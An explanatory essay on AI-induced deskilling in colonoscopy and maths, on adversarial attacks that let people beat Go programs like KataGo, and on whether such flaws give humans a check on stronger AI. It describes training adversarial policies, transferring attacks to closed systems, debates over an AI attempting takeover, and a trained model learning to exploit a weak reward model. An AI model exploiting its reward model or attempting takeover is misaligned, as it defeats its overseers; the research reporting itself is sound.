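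Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

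| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without help were still 31 percent lower than before. The researchers suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and became less motivated and focused when it was off.

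This is a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors' workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

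In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) mainly worries that the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou also notes that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find.

The examinations with the AI on are another reason for doubt. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If it had helped nearly as much in Poland, and the patients had stayed the same, the aided rate should have been well above 28.4 percent, but it was 25.3 percent. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both the aided and the unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues instead propose that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse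 at finding adenomas without it.

Studies elsewhere have not found a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they had to give it up. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

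| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate, 0.69, is therefore unlikely in this group, although the two studies used different measures. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because these doctors were still learning and might have improved more without AI.

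Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm might disappear once people stop using it. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study at a single centre, unaided detection did not decline over three years even though half the examination rooms had AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish one. In a published reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses.

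### Studying with a machine or handing it the work

Randomised experiments give better evidence that relying on AI can harm unaided performance, at least in the short term. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In one, everyone first solved three easy fraction problems alone. For the next 11 problems, about half had a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. The chatbot group solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others.

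The result depended on how people said they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot | Share of those who had it | Solved at the end | Change from the start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | −11 |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | +5 |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 |
| Had no chatbot | – | 77% | +1 |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so this table can't prove that asking for answers caused the damage. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, although they did about as well as the others on the first three problems.

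A likely explanation is that people learn by trying to solve a problem before they see the answer. Go players normally choose a move and then check it with the program, so they practise making decisions and have their mistakes corrected. The 13-year-old who cheated used the same kind of program to make the decisions, and so got no practice at making them. Colonoscopy with AI is in between, because the doctor still searches while the system marks the screen.

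Go players also know that their results will depend on how well they play without a program. The people in the fractions experiment didn't know that the chatbot would be taken away, and their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors will practise some skills less when a machine takes over part of a task. They think this is safe if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the machine fails, and they recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Such periods may not be enough by themselves, since the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately, which would show doctors how well they do alone, as tournaments do for Go players.

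## Does human skill give people a check on an AI that is much stronger?

Human skill gives people only a limited check on a Go program. A professional who overrules the program's move will usually choose a worse one. If the program is no longer available, people can carry on, but only at their own level. People can also beat a program by exploiting a weakness, but for the cyclic attack they needed another AI to show them how.

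### Can people correct single moves?

Suppose a professional gets advice from KataGo on every move and overrules it whenever they would have played something else. Every move is then the professional's own, so the advice makes no difference. To benefit from the program, the professional has to accept moves they disagree with.

The grades from earlier studies give a rough idea of what each disagreement costs. Korean professionals lost an average of 3.49 points of win rate per move. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 percent of professionals' moves match the program's choice, and those moves lose nothing. If the same share applies to the Korean games, the average loss on the other 60 percent is

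3.49 / 0.60 ≈ 5.8 points

This combines two studies that used different programs, and the 40 percent covers only the first 60 moves of each game. In an even game between two copies of a strong program, overruling one copy once would lower its chance of winning from 50 to about 44 percent, a drop of about 40 Elo points. If each further overruling lowered its strength by another 40 points, ten in total would reduce its chance to 9 percent.

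The program itself provides these grades, so they count almost every disagreement as a human mistake, even if the human was right. To allow for that, let p be the chance that the person is right, G the gain in win rate if they are, and L the loss if they aren't. Overruling the program pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

When G and L are about equal, the person has to be right more than half the time for overruling KataGo to help on average. In cyclic positions, the person can be right much less often, because KataGo may be about to lose a game it rates as won. A move that saves the ring might gain 90 points, so with L at 5.8, overruling KataGo would help on average even if the person were right only 7 percent of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because KataGo is usually so far ahead in these games that a wasted defensive move hardly matters.

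An amateur who knows about rings could therefore have improved the play of the 2022 version of KataGo by telling it when to defend. But the amateur would have had to notice the danger without the program's help. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's forecasts in the games it lost to the cyclic attacker stayed unusually inaccurate until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. A second program wouldn't have helped much, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge rings in the same way. People make many more mistakes than the programs, but they are useful here because their mistakes are different.

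Human players would rarely get the chance to correct the program. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu estimates that large rings of stones in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Someone watching ordinary games would have to stay alert through a thousand or more of them to make one useful correction. Professionals might also hesitate to step in, because they tend to assume that a program has already calculated the outcome when it leaves a group undefended.

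The amateur's advantage has also shrunk since Wu trained KataGo on cyclic positions. Someone who still overruled KataGo whenever stones formed a ring would mostly waste moves.

### What if the program is no longer available?

Professionals play without a program in every tournament. If all Go programs disappeared, tournaments would continue, and the players would mainly lose a way to study.

The outcome would be very different if only one side lost its program, because the best human would win about 2 games in 100 against KataGo's 2022 network with 512 visits. So the ability to take over from a program is valuable when human-level play is good enough, or when everybody gives up their programs together, but not against a rival who still has one.

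A person who takes over halfway through a game may also do worse than the program's win rate suggests, just as Shin Jin-seo lost a game that he started with a 99 percent win rate. If a program has steered the game into a fight that only a program can calculate, a person may not be able to keep the advantage.

### What does it take to exploit a weakness?

Kellin Pelrine played the programs without a computer's help, but he had learned the strategy from another program, which was trained to beat KataGo by playing about a million games against copies of it that did not learn. That training used 2,223 processor-days, which would take about nine days on 256 processors.

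It is much easier to get what such an attack needs for an open-source program than for a closed one:

| What the attacker needs | KataGo | A closed program, such as FineArt |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that doesn't change | anyone can download one | normally only the owner has one |
| The network's output for any position | anyone with a copy can see it | normally only the owner can see it |
| About a million games | nobody can stop someone playing their own copy | the owner can limit how often outsiders play |

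The developer of a closed program is therefore in the best position to find its weaknesses. Outside testers could also find them if the developer gave them a copy and enough computing power, but most users could not.

People have beaten FineArt with the cyclic strategy, because FineArt shares KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. This works only if the two systems are similar enough, and an outsider may not know whether they are until they try the attack.

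Human skill seems to help with this last step. In a discussion of Gleave and colleagues' post on LessWrong, an experienced Go player compares the trained attacker with people who have learned its strategy. The attacker often reaches a winning position and then makes several mistakes that would let its opponent escape. It never learned to avoid them because KataGo rarely took advantage. People are usually worse at setting up the trap, but once they are winning, they almost always close off every escape. The commenter thinks this makes the human version of the attack work better against other programs. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a research agenda from Adam Gleave's non-profit FAR AI, reports that a Go player on the team started beating Leela Zero frequently after only a few games of trial and error.

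### Would a program that changes stay beatable?

An update can stop an attack without removing the underlying weakness. Wu trained KataGo on cyclic positions, which stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker, and it won games again, including 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000 visits.

If the owner had released another update during the retraining, the attacker might have had to start adapting again. Frequent updates could protect a system even if each version had a weakness. But an update that isn't aimed at the weakness may leave it in place. The attacker trained against KataGo's strongest 2022 network also beat a much earlier version, though not the earliest one from KataGo's training.

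Wang and colleagues did not test a program that learns while someone is attacking it. The FAR AI agenda suggests that a system might detect an attack and learn to defend against it as it happens, and says that researchers have done little work on this. It also warns that attackers could then influence what the system learns, since their moves become part of its training.

A program that learned from each attempt to beat it would probably be much harder for a person to defeat. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the later attacks, and KataGo didn't change between them. If it had learned from them, it might have fixed the problem before he succeeded. People facing a program that did learn would need a private copy to practise on, so that neither the real system nor its owner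 could learn from their failures.

Successes are also hard to keep secret. Wang and colleagues gave Wu their game records, and he used them to train KataGo. Sharing the records was responsible because KataGo is a useful program, but it shows how quickly people can lose an advantage once they reveal it.

An exploit therefore gives people influence over a stronger AI only under narrow conditions. They need a similar system to practise on, and they have to be able to trigger the flaw in real use before anyone fixes it. They also have to gain something when the AI fails, as they always do in Go, where they win if the program loses.

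Researchers cannot easily tell in advance whether a search for a weakness will succeed. Gleave recalls in the LessWrong discussion that after his team blocked the passing attack, they doubted their method could beat the stronger KataGo and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the attacker suddenly found a strategy that worked. A team with less spare computing power might have stopped and concluded that KataGo was secure.

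### Are exploitable flaws reassuring?

Wang and colleagues conclude that making AI systems more capable doesn't always make them reliable enough. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it was far better than any human and had trained for a game in which the opponent is always trying to make it fail. They argue that if even KataGo had a serious weakness, many other systems probably do too. They acknowledge that Go programs might instead be unusually vulnerable, and suggest testing strong AI systems in other games.

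Gleave had expected to find some weaknesses, but he wrote on LessWrong that the experiments lowered his estimate of how much an AI system's reliability under attack improves with size.

One reader of the LessWrong post called the result "a curiosity at best" and expected further training to fix it. Another replied that fixing one weakness doesn't show that it was the last, and doubted that the first reader would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 against anyone finding a new one in 50 researcher-years of work. In 2024, researchers did find another successful attack, the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings.

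Some people take comfort from such flaws, because they suggest that humans could defeat a dangerous AI. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* ends with a joke about this. A commenter sarcastically celebrates that researchers can now remove a weakness that humans could use against AI, comparing it to the exhaust port that lets the rebels destroy the Death Star in *Star Wars*.

*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more detailed argument. The author expects almost all advanced AI systems to be fallible and unable to conquer the world. Developers will remove the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its main job, but many others will remain, so an AI that tried to take over would probably fail. The failure would warn people, who would then improve security and do more safety research, making it harder for the next AI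 to succeed.

A commenter objects that people will build a more capable AI if the first one fails. The author replies that humanity still wins if its defences improve faster than the AI systems do. Another commenter doubts that the remaining flaws would stop an AI from taking control, because it would need many of the abilities companies will want it to have, such as skill in strategy, cybersecurity and running large organisations.

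Go gives this argument mixed support. KataGo had a serious weakness at Go, the one thing it was trained to do, so serious flaws can survive even where developers most want to remove them. But KataGo's developer also learned from its failures what to fix. If people beat a dangerous AI once, the next version might not have the same weakness, and people might not find another one in time.

Other researchers answer that the same flaws make AI unsafe to use. Wang and colleagues warn of dire consequences if systems for financial trading or autonomous driving fail in similar ways. Gleave and colleagues point out that criminals and other hostile people would have a reason to look for such failures. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, said that people won't be able to use machine learning as widely as they would like if it is trivial to make it "do bad things".

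Gleave also told Scientific American in July 2024 that if researchers can't solve the problem in a game as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. In the same article, the computer scientist Huan Zhang says the results show that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build. Zhang considers this more important than what the results might superficially suggest, which is that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time.

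The FAR AI agenda focuses mainly on AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains to get high scores from the second. If the second model has a weakness, the first may learn to exploit it instead of giving better answers. The attacks on Go programs show that a system can exploit another that is much more capable overall. The agenda reports that an attacker could win decisively after only 0.3 percent as much training as KataGo, or 6 percent once KataGo had a defence against the passing attack.

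A critic on LessWrong thinks this problem is less serious because people keep rating new answers. When the first model finds a trick, people give it low ratings, and the second model learns to do the same. The weakness then mostly means that people have to provide more ratings. Gleave largely accepts this for tasks that people can judge, but points out that it stops working when the answers are too complex for them. In this argument, human skill is a check only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

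People who find these flaws reassuring mostly imagine using them against a hostile AI, while those who find them alarming mostly imagine hostile users exploiting them in a useful AI. The second group has the stronger case in practice, because it is easier to rehearse attacks on a useful AI that anyone can download or buy than on a hostile one that is trying to avoid defeat.

### How is Go different from other fields?

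Go's rules never change, so a strategy that beats a private copy of KataGo will probably beat the same version elsewhere. An attacker practising on a simulated power grid or stock market couldn't be so sure, because the real one might behave differently. But someone attacking a real system may have many more ways to interfere with it than an attacker in Go, who can only place a stone or pass.

Every game also has a clear winner, so the trained attacker could learn from a million results, and Pelrine knew at once whether his method had worked. In many other fields, people may not find out for years, or ever, whether they were right to overrule a machine.

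The whole board is visible in Go, so an amateur watching KataGo has the same information about the position as the program. A person supervising an AI that has read millions of documents or is monitoring thousands of sensors has less information than the AI, so they might disagree with it only because they are missing something.

Finally, losing a game does no lasting harm. Pelrine could fail more than 20 times and try again, and KataGo could lose thousands of games without hurting anyone. People may not get a second attempt against a dangerous AI, and a single failure by a useful AI could be a disaster.

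These differences make it unusually easy to find and practise exploits in Go. The attacks are strong evidence that an AI can be far better than people on average and still make terrible mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people could find and use such mistakes when it mattered. They also don't show that every AI must have them, since the FAR AI agenda notes that a program for a game as small as tic-tac-toe can be impossible to exploit.

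### When checking is easier than finding

In some fields, people can check work that they couldn't have done themselves. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials of degree d that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and give a number between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial's values vary enough, at least one bit must substantially influence the result.

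When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, a polynomial describes its chance of answering yes. An ordinary computer could imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter. The conjecture therefore implies that, on most strings, a quantum computer can't answer such questions with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

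In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. It shows that some bit has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof but gives two reasons for believing it: Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified it, and human experts have worked through and understood it. Researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written their own explanation. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given more years.

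People can check a proof this way because it contains all the steps that lead to its conclusion. A Go move doesn't come with those steps, and proving that it is the best move would require accounting for every possible reply, which no computer can do for most positions. People can check a short sequence that ends in a capture, which is why Pelrine could understand and use the cyclic attack once a program had found it. They usually can't check a quiet opening move except by asking a program or seeing how the game turns out.

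Even in mathematics, people's understanding can fall behind what AI produces. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that only some had Lean certificates and that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One solved a problem that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without asking an AI model to piece together claims from different parts of it.

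The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than 200 days to read at one line per second without a break. Lean can check the steps, but people still have to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they meant to prove.

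They also have to work out what a theorem means. After the announcement about Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson explained that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The proof doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers.
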